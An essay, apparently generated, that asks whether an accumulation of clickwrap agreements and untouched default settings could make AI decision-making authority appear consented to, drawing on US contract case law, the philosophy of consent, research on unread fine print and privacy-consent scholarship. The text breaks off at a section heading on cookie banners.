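# Clickwrap Agreements, Default Settings and Apparent Consent to AI Authority

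## The question and the argument to be tested

People accept most digital services in one of two ways. They click a button or tick a box that refers to a set of terms (a clickwrap agreement), or they leave in place a default, the setting that applies if they do nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now reach people in the same two ways, and some of these systems make decisions, such as which medical claims an insurer pays. Each acceptance looks trivial on its own, but could many of them add up until AI systems appear to rule by consent, without anyone having chosen that outcome? This is a question for contract law and psychology as much as for political philosophy.

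### One user, six acceptances

In the first year of an invented case, Irene's email provider adds an AI assistant that sorts her mail and drafts replies. It comes switched on, and she leaves it on. In the second year, she installs an AI agent that orders household goods for her and clicks "I agree" under a link to terms she does not open. In the third year, her bank introduces an AI adviser and emails her that continued use of the account means acceptance. In the fourth year, her employer hands the shift rota to an AI scheduler, and she ticks a box in the staff portal because it will not show her next shifts until she does. In the fifth year, she renews her health insurance using a form that mentions automated claims handling on its ninth page. In the sixth year, she applies to the city for help with her rent through an online form that will not submit unless she ticks a box about "automated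 assessment".

By then, successive updates have moved most of these systems from making suggestions to making decisions. The assistant decides which messages she sees, and the agent decides what she buys. The bank's adviser sets her overdraft, the scheduler sets her hours, and the insurer's system determines which treatments it covers. The city's triage system ranks her application, and a low rank means no official reads it this year. When Irene complains at a council meeting that machines run her life, a councillor looks at the record and answers that she agreed to it six times.

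Parts of the story are already common. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that private insurers in the United States widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, even for people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. They think AI has entered government gradually and "largely without our notice or consent". The councillor would reply that Irene had a notice every time, or at least a switch, and that she consented.

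### What consent does

That reply has force because consent changes what other people may do. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares this power to magic, in that people can, by an act of will, create obligations for themselves by promising and rights for others by consenting. Consent, in Hurd's phrase, "turns a trespass into a dinner party". It also turns a battery into a handshake and a theft into a gift. Consent can determine whether an act wrongs somebody even when the visible events are much the same.

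Hurd separated two ways this can happen. Usually consent makes an otherwise wrong act right. Sometimes it gives only what she called a "stained permission", where the act remains in some sense wrong but nobody, including the person who consented, keeps a right that the other refrain from it. An insurer that runs a crude claims system might have only a stained permission. It could be treating Irene shabbily, yet she would have no claim against it if her consent was valid.

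Whether Irene's consent was good depends partly on what consent is. Hurd holds that it is a state of mind, in which a person intends the very thing that would make the other's act wrong without her consent. An outward sign is morally unnecessary on this view, though the law may have practical reasons to demand one. Irene's tick in the staff portal is then at most evidence of consent, and rather poor evidence, since she ticked the box to see her shifts. Other philosophers require some outward behaviour. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) treats this as a live debate, along with what determines the scope of consent, meaning the set of actions it permits. Scope matters on either view, because people consent to acts under a description. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination. His consent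 would not cover the same touch for another purpose.

To be valid, and so change what others may do to a person, consent must be given with enough knowledge, freedom and competence. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, which diagnoses a wider "crisis of consent" in American law, find that philosophers broadly agree on these conditions, though they dispute the details. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), adds that the person must intend to give consent and that the content must be acceptable, so nobody can consent to become a slave.

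Irene is a sober, competent adult, but her knowledge is in doubt. She did not open the terms (almost nobody does), and she could not have learned from any version of them in the second year what the purchasing agent would be doing in the sixth. A defender of the councillor could reply that Irene could have clicked the link, and that Simmons excuses only ignorance that is not the person's own negligent fault. Some writers on medical consent go further and hold that a patient needs only the opportunity to choose well, whether or not she uses it. This seems fair for a one-page leaflet on a single operation, but it is much weaker where the document leaves the provider free to change the service later, because then even careful reading would not have given Irene the knowledge.

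Hurd and Simmons disagree about when consent is free, and this affects the result. Hurd argues that consent fails only under conditions that would excuse a wrongdoer from blame, so duress makes consent unfree only if it comes from other people, not from circumstances alone. Simmons also rules out consent obtained through exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. Irene's tick for the scheduler might count as free under Hurd's test, because her employer made no open threat, but it looks doubtful under Simmons's, because refusing would have left her without a rota.

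*Consent and Dispute Resolution Clauses* (Kim, 2025) proposes a sliding scale: the more an act could diminish a person's future autonomy, the more knowledge and freedom consent to it requires. Buying a 20-dollar toaster requires very little of either, while open-heart surgery requires a great deal. Kim considers even the surgical patient's consent defective, because illness leaves so little choice. On this scale, the email assistant is close to the toaster, and the claims system and the rent triage are much closer to the surgery, yet Irene gave all six about the same brief attention when she accepted them. Kim also points out that a contract holds people to what they promised earlier, whereas consent concerns the present and can lapse. A click from the second year may therefore still bind Irene in contract after she has stopped consenting.

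### Permission, obligation and a right to rule

"She agreed" is also ambiguous. Irene may have permitted an act, taken on an obligation, or granted a right to rule, and these have very different consequences.

Permission is the most modest form of consent. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes a 1976 definition in which Simmons describes consent as giving another person a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act. When Irene lets the purchasing agent spend 200 dollars a month of her money, she gives it such a right, but she takes on no new obligation to anyone and can cancel.

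An obligation binds Irene herself, so if she promises the bank a monthly fee for its adviser, she must pay it. People can also acquire obligations through their conduct, but less easily than a posted notice might suggest. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a park with a sign saying that everyone who enters must abide by certain rules. As *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* retells the example, people typically walk in to enjoy the park, without intending to undertake an obligation. Raz therefore held that behaviour amounts to consent only if the person believes that it will change someone's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts in that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. The bank's notice about "continued use" is like the park sign, and Irene kept using her account because her wages are paid into it.

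The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three ideas that writers often conflate. A body has a liberty to rule if it is justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. It has a power to impose duties if its directives create them, as when a legislature's speed limit gives drivers a new duty. It has a right to rule in the full sense if it has the liberty, the power, and a claim on its subjects that corresponds to their duties. Most theorists add that the directives of a genuine authority give subjects reasons to comply that do not depend on the directives' content. The driver should keep to 55 miles an hour because the authority set that limit, even if 60 would have been as sensible.

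Consent to a ruler therefore does more than grant a permission or make a single promise. Under the consent theory of the state, as described in the same entry, the subject takes on a duty to follow a broad range of directives, gives the state a power to create further duties for her, and hands over part of her power to regulate her life. Even John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher most associated with the theory, held that no one's consent could empower a government to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish its subjects.

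Authority can also be narrower. A manager may direct employees only at work, and Irene presumably accepted that limited authority when she took her job. If the AI scheduler exercises any authority over her, that authority is probably the manager's. She did nothing similar to accept even limited authority from the purchasing agent or the email assistant.

### Legal effect, moral validity and appearance

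The councillor's record shows what Irene did. Contract law relies largely on such records. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would conclude from a party's outward conduct that she intended to be bound, so contractual consent is, in Kim's words, "constructive rather than actual". The outward act is assent, and it can create a contract whatever the person knew or thought. Kim calls it a legal fiction to treat a click as a manifestation of consent, because the consumer did not necessarily intend it that way.

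Consent can therefore have legal effect without moral validity, or the reverse. Levinson and Pozen observe that the law mostly treats consent as all or nothing, while its moral quality varies by degrees, both above and below the legal threshold. Irene's click for the purchasing agent may be fully binding in law but carry little moral weight. Conversely, on Hurd's view, a person who silently but sincerely agrees has already changed what another may morally do, even if no court could ever find proof of the agreement.

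Apparent consent is conduct that looks like consent to an observer, or that someone cites as consent, whether or not the person validly consented. For example, Irene may have left the email assistant's switch untouched because she decided to keep the assistant or because she never noticed the setting, and the record is the same in both cases.

Writers on political power draw a similar distinction between two senses of legitimacy. In the moral sense, legitimacy is the standing to rule. Sociologists often use the word descriptively, for rule that people largely accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* opens with the question of which concept is meant. A government, or software working for one, could be accepted without having the moral standing to rule.

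### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the councillor's case runs as follows.

1. A click, or a default left untouched, is agreement to what the provider offers.
2. That agreement is morally valid.
3. Agreements to the parts add up to agreement to the whole.
4. Agreeing to a service includes agreeing to the authority that the service comes to exercise.
5. Acceptance by enough users authorises rule over a public.

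If all five are true, AI authority can rest on creeping consent. AI authority is a position in which an AI system's decisions settle what people may or must do. Creeping consent occurs when many small acceptances add up to apparent consent to a large arrangement, though none of them was about that arrangement. The AI's authority would extend even to Irene's neighbours, who may not have clicked on anything.

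The premises form a chain, so the full conclusion fails if any one of them does. Some could still hold for one system and fail for another. For example, Irene may well have validly agreed to the purchasing agent but not to the triage. The argument reads smoothly in large part because the word "agreement" changes meaning from one premise to the next. At first it means assent, which is outward conduct. In the second premise it has to mean valid consent, and in the last two it has to mean the grant of a right to rule.

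The argument is a reconstruction, and few people would defend all of it. American courts act on something like the first premise when they enforce terms that consumers have clicked through. Locke and his successors have defended premises similar to the last one, but they treat living in a country, rather than clicking, as consent. People who worry about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control as institutions come to rely on AI, would see Irene's six years as something that happened to her without her really choosing it.

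An argument that nobody defends can still do harm if people act as though it were sound, and experiments on consumer contracts suggest that they might. In four studies for *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020), Furth-Matzkin and Sommers gave people scenarios in which a seller lies about a product, the written contract contradicts the lie, and the buyer signs without reading it. Respondents without legal training, unlike those with it, thought that the buyer had consented and that the contract would be enforced as written. The fine print also made people less inclined to sue, complain or warn others about the firm, and telling them about the laws against deception only partly undid this effect.

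Wilkinson-Ryan, a scholar of law and psychology, takes a similar view in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (2014). She writes that people regard consent to boilerplate (standard terms that one party writes and offers without negotiation) as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms, yet hold the consumer strictly to both. In her later article, *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, she argues from empirical evidence that the mere presence of fine print discourages reasonable challenges to unfair deals.

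The fraud studies concern hypothetical sales and record what people think and say they would want to do. None of the scenarios involved a public body or an AI system, so applying the results to Irene's council meeting is a guess, though a fairly natural one. What the respondents seem to feel is close to a respectable philosophical idea. In *The Normative Force of Consent*, Hurd (2015) examines eight accounts of what consent does, and on two of them it only rules out later complaint about acts that may still be serious wrongs. Those accounts concern people who really did consent, whereas the buyers in the fraud scenarios had been deceived, and a signature was enough to make complaint seem less worthwhile.

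The councillor may therefore never have to defend any of the five premises. If Irene and the rest of the room accept that six ticks and clicks settle the matter, she sits down and the systems stay in use. Philosophers say a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or enough of its officials, believe it has the right to rule. A widespread belief that everyone had agreed could help give AI systems that kind of authority, even if all five premises were false.

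## What a click agrees to in contract law

American contract law provides the best support for the councillor's first premise, that a click is agreement to what the provider offers. Under its objective theory, outward conduct settles whether a person has assented. Judge Ryan Nelson collected the standard statements of the theory in a concurrence to *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to a treatise he quotes, a person shows assent if she acts deliberately and knows, or ought to know, that the other party might reasonably take the act as agreement. A bidder who raises her hand at an auction to greet a friend may therefore have agreed to buy the item on sale. The theory protects the auctioneer, who cannot know what she intended.

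Courts apply the theory to websites with a two-part test. Unless the user actually knew of the terms, the company must show that the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the user then took some action that unambiguously showed agreement. Most recent cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and often bar customers from suing as a group. Typically a customer sues over a charge, the company invokes its arbitration clause, the customer replies that she never agreed to the terms, and the company has to prove that she did.

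Whether a court enforces online terms depends heavily on how the screen presents them. Courts usually refuse to enforce a browsewrap, meaning online terms meant to bind anyone who merely uses the site. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Arbitration in Rugs.com Case* reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a rug seller's argument that shoppers had accepted its terms just by using its website. Courts routinely enforce clickwraps, and they usually enforce scrollwraps, which make the user scroll through the whole text before she can click to agree. Many of the hard cases concern the sign-in wrap, where the user presses a button such as "Continue" or "Place order" because she wants the service, and small print nearby says that pressing it means agreement.

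### From *Specht* to the sign-in screens

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by pressing a "Download" button. The page mentioned licence terms only below the button, where users had to scroll to see them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the users had not agreed to those terms. In *Feldman v. Google* (2007), a lawyer who had bought advertising from Google complained that it had charged him for fraudulent clicks. To open his account, he had ticked a box marked "Yes, I agree to the above terms and conditions", beneath a window containing the text. A federal court in Pennsylvania enforced a clause in the terms that sent his lawsuit to California, regardless of whether he had read them.

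In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a man ordered two discounted tablets online and the bookseller cancelled the order. Every page of its site had a link to the terms near the checkout buttons. The Ninth Circuit held that placing the link there was not enough, because the site had never asked him to do anything to show agreement. Three years later, in *Meyer v. Uber*, the Second Circuit upheld a registration screen with a visible link to the terms. Judge Denny Chin acknowledged that many users would not bother to read them, but called this "the choice the user makes".

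In 2025 the Ninth Circuit became much stricter about sign-in wraps with its decision in *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc*. The customer had bought a trial membership for fitness classes and passed three screens that mentioned terms of use. On the first, the notice was in small grey type below a Facebook button that she had no reason to look at. The second had a notice that she agreed "by signing up", but its button was labelled "Continue". The third had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", but did not explain that pressing the button meant agreeing. The majority held that three inadequate notices did not together amount to an adequate one. Judge Jay Bybee dissented because he thought she had received three clear notices and agreed three times. He warned that tiny differences between websites would now produce opposite results.

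*Godun* followed within two months. The customers had paid between one and five dollars to ask an expert a question, and the site had enrolled them in subscriptions costing 46 to 60 dollars a month. Some had seen a pre-ticked box beside a statement that they agreed to the terms. The court found no contract because the page didn't explain which action would count as agreement. In a footnote, it added that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves, because the agreement would then have been a clickwrap, which is presumptively enforceable. Nelson wrote both the majority opinion, which followed precedent, and the concurrence, in which he said he thought that precedent was wrong. He complained that the court was coming close to demanding "magic words" that paper contracts don't need.

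Bybee's prediction has held up fairly well. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, in April 2026, a district judge in California considered ClassPass's screens again and sent the customer to arbitration. One of the screens she saw referred to "the button" although it had two, and the judge read "the" as "either". In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*, Goldman (2026), a law professor who blogs about these cases, compares this area of law to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He also points out that the judge relied repeatedly on what consumers expect without citing any evidence about consumers.

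Later rulings followed the same pattern. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), two buyers of alarm equipment were not bound by one set of terms, partly because the notice referred to "submitting this number" while the button read "Next". One of them still had to arbitrate because he had separately accepted terms on another form. The National Law Review's *Notice and Assent* describes two more decisions from November 2026. A Ninth Circuit panel found the notice on the loan site LendingTree too hard to see. The next day, another panel accepted that a video service's terms were visible but found that the service had never told users on the sign-up screen which click would signal agreement. The National Law Review's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* reports that, also in 2026, the Eleventh Circuit released a customer of the online platform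 Zeus Networks from its arbitration clause, while the Sixth Circuit enforced one against a customer of Rocket Mortgage.

Courts give companies that sell AI services no special treatment. Devin Rose opened a free account with Grok, xAI's chatbot, in March 2025. That July he paid $30 for a month of the paid version, SuperGrok, which he says renewed without clear warning and was almost impossible to cancel. xAI argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he opened the free account. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), a federal judge rejected the argument in October 2026 because the sign-up page had not made the terms conspicuous enough. xAI had already lost a similar dispute, which Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, calls embarrassing. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, decided in Pennsylvania in May 2026, the judge required customers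 who had seen a clickwrap-style screen to arbitrate, but not one who had seen only an earlier version.

These companies can easily fix the problem by having customers tick a box to agree. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a dating site's terms because the customer had ticked an "Agree" box, even though the links to the terms were not in a contrasting colour. In *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2025) therefore advises companies to use two clicks if they want certainty. The second click makes the customer's agreement clearer without informing her any further about the terms.

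### What the assent covers

Even when a click counts as assent, nobody supposes that the customer decided on each clause. The best-known account of what she does agree to comes from Karl Llewellyn, the American scholar who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that the customer does not specifically assent to the individual clauses on a form. She specifically assents only to the few "dickered" terms, which the parties bargained over, and to the broad type of transaction. She also gives a blanket assent to "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided they do not alter or eviscerate the reasonable meaning of the dickered terms.

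When Irene installed the purchasing agent, then, she specifically agreed to an agent that buys household goods within a budget of 200 dollars a month. Her blanket assent would cover a sensible rule about refunds or late deliveries. It would not cover a clause that let the agent ignore the budget, since that would destroy the deal she thought she was making. (Clauses that let a firm rewrite its terms later are a further difficulty.)

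Llewellyn saw dangers in form contracts. McColgan (2025), in *A Farewell to the Information Model in Standard Form Contracts*, quotes his remark that they amount to "the exercise of unofficial government of some by others, via private law". Other twentieth-century American scholars, such as Friedrich Kessler, compared form contracts to private legislation. With the idea of blanket assent, Llewellyn tried to define how much of this private government a customer could plausibly have accepted.

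The Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts (2024), published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that restates the law for courts, says that standard terms become part of the contract if the consumer assents to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. She does not have to read the terms or agree to each one. Some terms may arrive after the purchase, such as on a leaflet in the box, if she had notice that they existed, gets a fair chance to read them and can still withdraw without unreasonable cost.

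The Restatement makes terms easy to adopt, but in exchange it directs courts to refuse to enforce unconscionable terms and protects consumers against deception. This follows the spirit of Llewellyn's approach but shifts the burden to whoever challenges a term. Llewellyn held that customers never assented to unreasonable terms, whereas under the Restatement an unfair term can satisfy the rules on adoption and appear valid until someone persuades a court to strike it out. McColgan notes that much of the criticism of the Restatement concerns its treatment of assent.

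### Radin's denial and Ben-Shahar's reply

Margaret Jane Radin thinks even blanket assent concedes too much. Her book *Boilerplate* (2013) argues that people cannot agree to terms when they do not know that the terms exist or what rights they remove. She calls this "sheer ignorance" and compares it to the position of a patient whose hospital uses his tissue for profit without telling him. Her objection is also political, because firms use a document nobody voted for to delete wholesale the rights that legislatures and courts have given buyers, including warranties, remedies and access to a public court. *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises her proposals that courts refuse to enforce boilerplate altogether and apply the ordinary background law instead, and that firms pay damages if they deliberately strip people of basic legal rights.

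Radin and Robin Kar developed a different argument in *Pseudo-Contract and Shared Meaning Analysis* (2019). They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in conversation assume a degree of cooperation, so each expects the other to say what is relevant, in a form that can be understood, and no more than is needed. On their view, the content of a contract is what the parties communicated to each other under those norms. A firm that attaches forty pages it knows its customers will not read is not communicating the contents to them. Kar and Radin call such text "pseudo-contract". They think courts came to treat it as contract by gradually moving, over several decades, from the idea that a customer had notice of a text to the idea that she had agreed to it. On this account, Irene and the agent's maker agreed on the shopping and the budget, and most of the rest of the document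 is pseudo-contract.

Ben-Shahar answers that Radin compares boilerplate with something that never existed. In her example of a proper contract, Sally buys John's bicycle for 120 dollars and they shake on it. But if a wheel falls off, their rights depend on rules about damages, perhaps local custom, and the law of implied warranties, which takes up 325 pages of a leading treatise. Sally knows none of this. Ben-Shahar concludes that she is at least as ignorant as a buyer who skips a page of fine print, and that the fine print may well be simpler than the law behind her handshake. He also calls it a myth that informed consent, the kind doctors seek from patients, could replace boilerplate across ordinary commerce. He thinks consumers care about what a deal does for them, and that standard terms keep down costs and prices.

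He is right that ignorance of legal detail, as in the bicycle example, cannot by itself cancel an agreement, since otherwise hardly anyone would ever have made one. But John did not write the law of warranties, whereas the firm wrote its own fine print and had every reason to favour itself. Ben-Shahar assumes, for the sake of argument, that binding people to terms they did not know about is in some way offensive, and he defends enforcement by its effects on buyers' welfare. If that defence succeeds, it shows that courts should often enforce Irene's terms, but not that she consented to them.

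### How few people read

One welfare argument holds that a few careful readers can protect buyers who don't read the terms. A seller usually cannot tell who has read its terms, so it must offer everyone the same ones. If enough careful buyers would walk away from a nasty clause, the seller does better to remove it for everyone. Economists of law have relied on this "informed minority" argument since the 1970s, and it would give non-readers like Irene a reason to trust the terms they skip.

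*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether enough shoppers read licence agreements to discipline sellers. It used browsing records rather than self-reports, covering 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those stayed too briefly to have read more than a small part of it. The researchers concluded that readers were too few to discipline sellers. The study is strong direct evidence on reading, but it counts only visits to the licence page, so it misses shoppers who learned about a bad clause from a review or a friend.

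Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) ran the better-known test in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, inviting 543 university students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Some 74% skipped the privacy policy by using a quick-join option. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would take an average adult about 16 minutes to read. One clause required users to give up their first-born child as payment for access, and 98% missed it. The researchers inferred this from the students' answers when asked whether the terms raised any concerns, so a few may have noticed the clause and taken it for a joke. In a later study of older adults, 83% accepted terms that obliged them to donate a kidney.

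No court would enforce either clause, but the results show how little a firm can learn about people from their clicks. Its records look the same whether someone accepted a kidney clause or a refund policy.

McColgan thinks people are sensible not to read contract terms. Most contracts cause no trouble, a customer who finds a bad clause cannot change it, and the likely benefit of reading does not justify the hours it would take. He doubts that AI tools for reading contracts will change this. They can summarise terms quickly, but AI also makes terms cheaper to write, and a customer has little reason to summarise terms she can only accept or reject.

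### Why unread terms feel binding

People often feel bound by a contract they never read, even when it is used against them. In *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015) used questionnaires to find out what ordinary people think makes a contract. Respondents focused on formalities, such as signing a document, and paid little attention to whether anyone had actually agreed, whereas official doctrine emphasizes agreement over formalities.

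In Wilkinson-Ryan's experiments on fine print, defects in how a firm obtained agreement mattered a good deal when people judged whether a contract had been properly made, but made almost no difference when they judged who was to blame for the harm that followed. The explanations she tested included motivated reasoning and the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. It is much easier to picture Irene reading the one clause that later hurt her than to picture her reading everything she accepted that year.

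A clause can have this effect even when it has no legal force. Furth-Matzkin, who ran the fraud studies with Sommers, also tested tenants in an experiment published as *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019). Tenants who read a lease with a clause that shifted the landlord's legal responsibilities onto them were much more likely than other tenants to accept costs that the law places on the landlord.

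Together, these findings suggest how people come to mistake a legal fiction for real consent. They learn that clicks are binding, and some infer that they must have agreed. When something goes wrong, they blame themselves and drop the matter, and the firm can then point to millions of customers who never objected. The experiments mostly use invented scenarios, so they probably miss some of the anger that real losses provoke. Chabolla and Rose, for example, went to court, but unlike most people disputing a 30-dollar charge, they had lawyers to tell them that the terms might not bind them.

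### Policing terms without the pretence

McColgan, in the *German Law Journal*, would abandon assent to standard terms altogether. To protect customers, the law can try to inform them through notices and tick boxes, or it can have courts control the content of the terms. He argues that each approach undermines the reason for the other. If customers read and understood their contracts, a judge who struck out a clause would be overriding a free choice. But there is little point in making customers click through terms if judges reliably remove the unfair ones.

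Under his proposal, the customer would still have to agree to the core bargain, such as the product and the price. The firm's standard terms would then apply without any notice or click. The firm would have to keep every version of its terms in a public archive on its website, so that customers could look up their rights when a dispute arose, which is when most first want to know them. It would also have to prove that it used the same terms for all contracts of that type.

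The proposal depends on strong judicial control of unfair terms. European Union law already bans standard terms that, contrary to good faith, cause a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. American judges mostly rely on unconscionability, which requires both a lack of meaningful choice and unreasonably one-sided terms, and they intervene much less readily. If the United States abolished notice and assent without changing the rest of its law, Rose would lose the argument that kept him out of arbitration and gain nothing in return. McColgan accepts that where judicial control is weak, it would have to be strengthened.

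McColgan illustrates the oddity of the present system with a German case from 2021 about whether Facebook could remove a user's post under its hate speech rules. The judges discussed free speech at length, but they also had to examine the design of the box the user had ticked when he joined. McColgan asks whether a defect in the box would make anyone more comfortable with hate speech on Facebook. He still sees a role for real consent in decisions so personal that nobody else should make them, such as those about medical treatment and organ donation. An AI system's decision about which treatments an insurer will pay for seems closer to those decisions than to a baggage allowance, although McColgan does not discuss such systems.

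His proposal would be awkward for the councillor, because firms would impose standard terms openly, as rules that courts supervise, and Irene's record would contain fewer ticked boxes to cite.

### What the first premise gains

Existing American law supports the first premise for some of Irene's six acceptances. Her "I agree" to the purchasing agent is a clickwrap agreement, and a court would very probably enforce its ordinary terms. Her tick for the shift scheduler has the same form. The insurance renewal is less certain, because a judge might not accept a mention on the ninth page as reasonable notice.

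The bank has a weaker case because it relied on continued use. *FROM CLICK TO CONTRACT*, in the National Law Review, reports that in *Baker v. Yahoo* (2026) a federal court in New York counted continued use after an emailed notice as acceptance of new terms. But the longer-standing users in that case had also clicked "I Accept" or "Agree" on a pop-up, and Irene clicked nothing. With the email assistant, she received no message telling her that inaction would count as agreement, so a court that rejects browsewraps would have no act of hers to rely on. The city's form had a tick box, but she was asking for public help with her rent, and the rules on clickwraps grew out of commercial sales.

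If Irene has made a contract, the agent's maker can charge its fee, insist on arbitration if that clause is valid, and close her account if she breaks the rules. The contract does not oblige her to follow whatever instructions the software later gives. A clause imposing that duty would probably be what Llewellyn called unreasonable or indecent, and Kar and Radin would say it never became part of the contract. Even a court that followed the Restatement could strike it out as unconscionable.

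Irene's clicks also cannot commit other people merely because they use the same service. An Uber passenger was severely injured in a crash during a ride his wife had ordered, and he had never opened an account himself. According to Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Uber could not force him into arbitration because he had never agreed to its terms.

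## Why privacy scholars call most digital consent fictional

Contract law can hold Irene to a click whether or not her consent was good. The second premise also requires that her agreement was morally valid. Privacy scholars have long debated when such agreement is valid, because privacy law lets firms do so much once a person has agreed. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) concludes that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. He limits his argument to privacy and warns that consent works quite differently elsewhere. His argument is still relevant to Irene because all six of her systems run on data about her, and their providers used the same notices, switches and tick boxes that firms use to collect data.

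### Notice and choice, and the European alternative

American privacy law mostly follows a model called notice and choice. A company posts a notice about what it does with personal data, and the law treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't opt out. The model began in the late 1990s as self-regulation. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, endorsed it and pursued companies that broke the promises in their notices. A 1999 statute required banks to send customers a notice and let them opt out of some data sharing. Solove cites a survey in which only 0.5% of bank customers had opted out.

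The other 99.5% were not necessarily content, because many people misunderstand what a privacy notice is. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, which Solove also cites, 52% of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all their information confidential. Somebody who believes that has no reason to look for an opt-out. Solove holds that inaction shows only inertia and inattention. If he is right, Irene's untouched email switch and her continued use of the bank account are not evidence of what she wanted.

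The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard, defining consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent is freely given only if she has a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Specific consent requires a separate opt-in for each purpose. It is informed only if she knows at least who will use which data, for what purpose, and that she can withdraw. The requirement that consent be unambiguous rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. The firm must also be able to prove that she consented.

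Most of Irene's record would fail this definition, including her silence about the email assistant and the bank's adviser. European regulators advise employers not to rely on consent for most uses of staff data, because employees can hardly refuse, and the GDPR's preamble casts similar doubt on consent given to public authorities. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and the employer or the city could rely on another, such as a task in the public interest. (Article 22 separately limits decisions made solely by machines.) The scheduler and the rent triage might then run lawfully, but the councillor could no longer say that Irene had agreed to them.

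Solove considers the European model far superior to notice and choice but thinks it fails too. A click is weak evidence that someone understood the terms. He cites research by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a co-author of the study of software shoppers, which found that making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only 1%. Better drafting cannot solve the problem either, because short notices leave out what matters and long ones go unread. In an experiment by Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. He would have to question the engineers, read the contracts with other firms and inspect the security measures, and then do the same for thousands of other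 organisations.

The number of requests is perhaps the hardest problem for the European model. A 2008 study estimated that a person would need about 200 hours a year to read every relevant privacy notice, and notices have grown since. If the law requires consent more often, people give each request less thought. Solove adds that an explicit click might embolden firms, since it gives them documented permission where they previously had only the user's silence. He offers this as a possibility, without data, but the councillor's confidence in his record fits it well.

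### Unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent

Richards and Hartzog (2019), in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, name three defects in consent. Consent is unwitting when people do not understand the legal terms, the technology or the likely consequences of agreeing. It is coerced when they would lose too much by refusing for the choice to be voluntary. It is incapacitated when the person cannot give valid consent, as with a young child.

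Unwitting consent is the most common defect in Irene's record. It is clearest in the insurance renewal, because hardly anyone who read "automated claims handling" on the ninth page of a form would realize that software may refuse to pay for an operation. The problem is less severe with the purchasing agent, because Irene understood the shopping and the budget, though not what later versions of the agent would do. She may not have known that there was anything to accept with the email assistant.

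Irene's consent to the scheduler and the rent form was coerced, at least in the broad sense of the word, because she could not refuse and still get her shifts or help with the rent. The bank is an intermediate case, because she could have moved her account, with some trouble over her wages and bills. Her consent was never incapacitated, since she is a competent adult, but the same screens would accept a click from a twelve-year-old or a man with advanced dementia.

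Richards and Hartzog think digital consent can be valid, and they expect it to be most valid when requests are infrequent, the possible harms are easy to imagine, and people have reason to choose consciously and seriously. The purchasing agent comes closest to meeting these conditions. Irene installed it once, she could easily picture it wasting her money, and the money was hers to lose. She had far more reason to take the rent application seriously, but thinking carefully about the tick box could not have helped her, because the form accepted only one answer.

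The same analysis explains the "privacy paradox", the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they give away their data. Richards and Hartzog attribute this gap to companies steering people against their own interests, which weak consumer protection makes easier, rather than to hypocrisy. If they are right, a defender of the second premise cannot infer from millions of clicks that people do not mind what they accepted.

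### What cookie banners reveal

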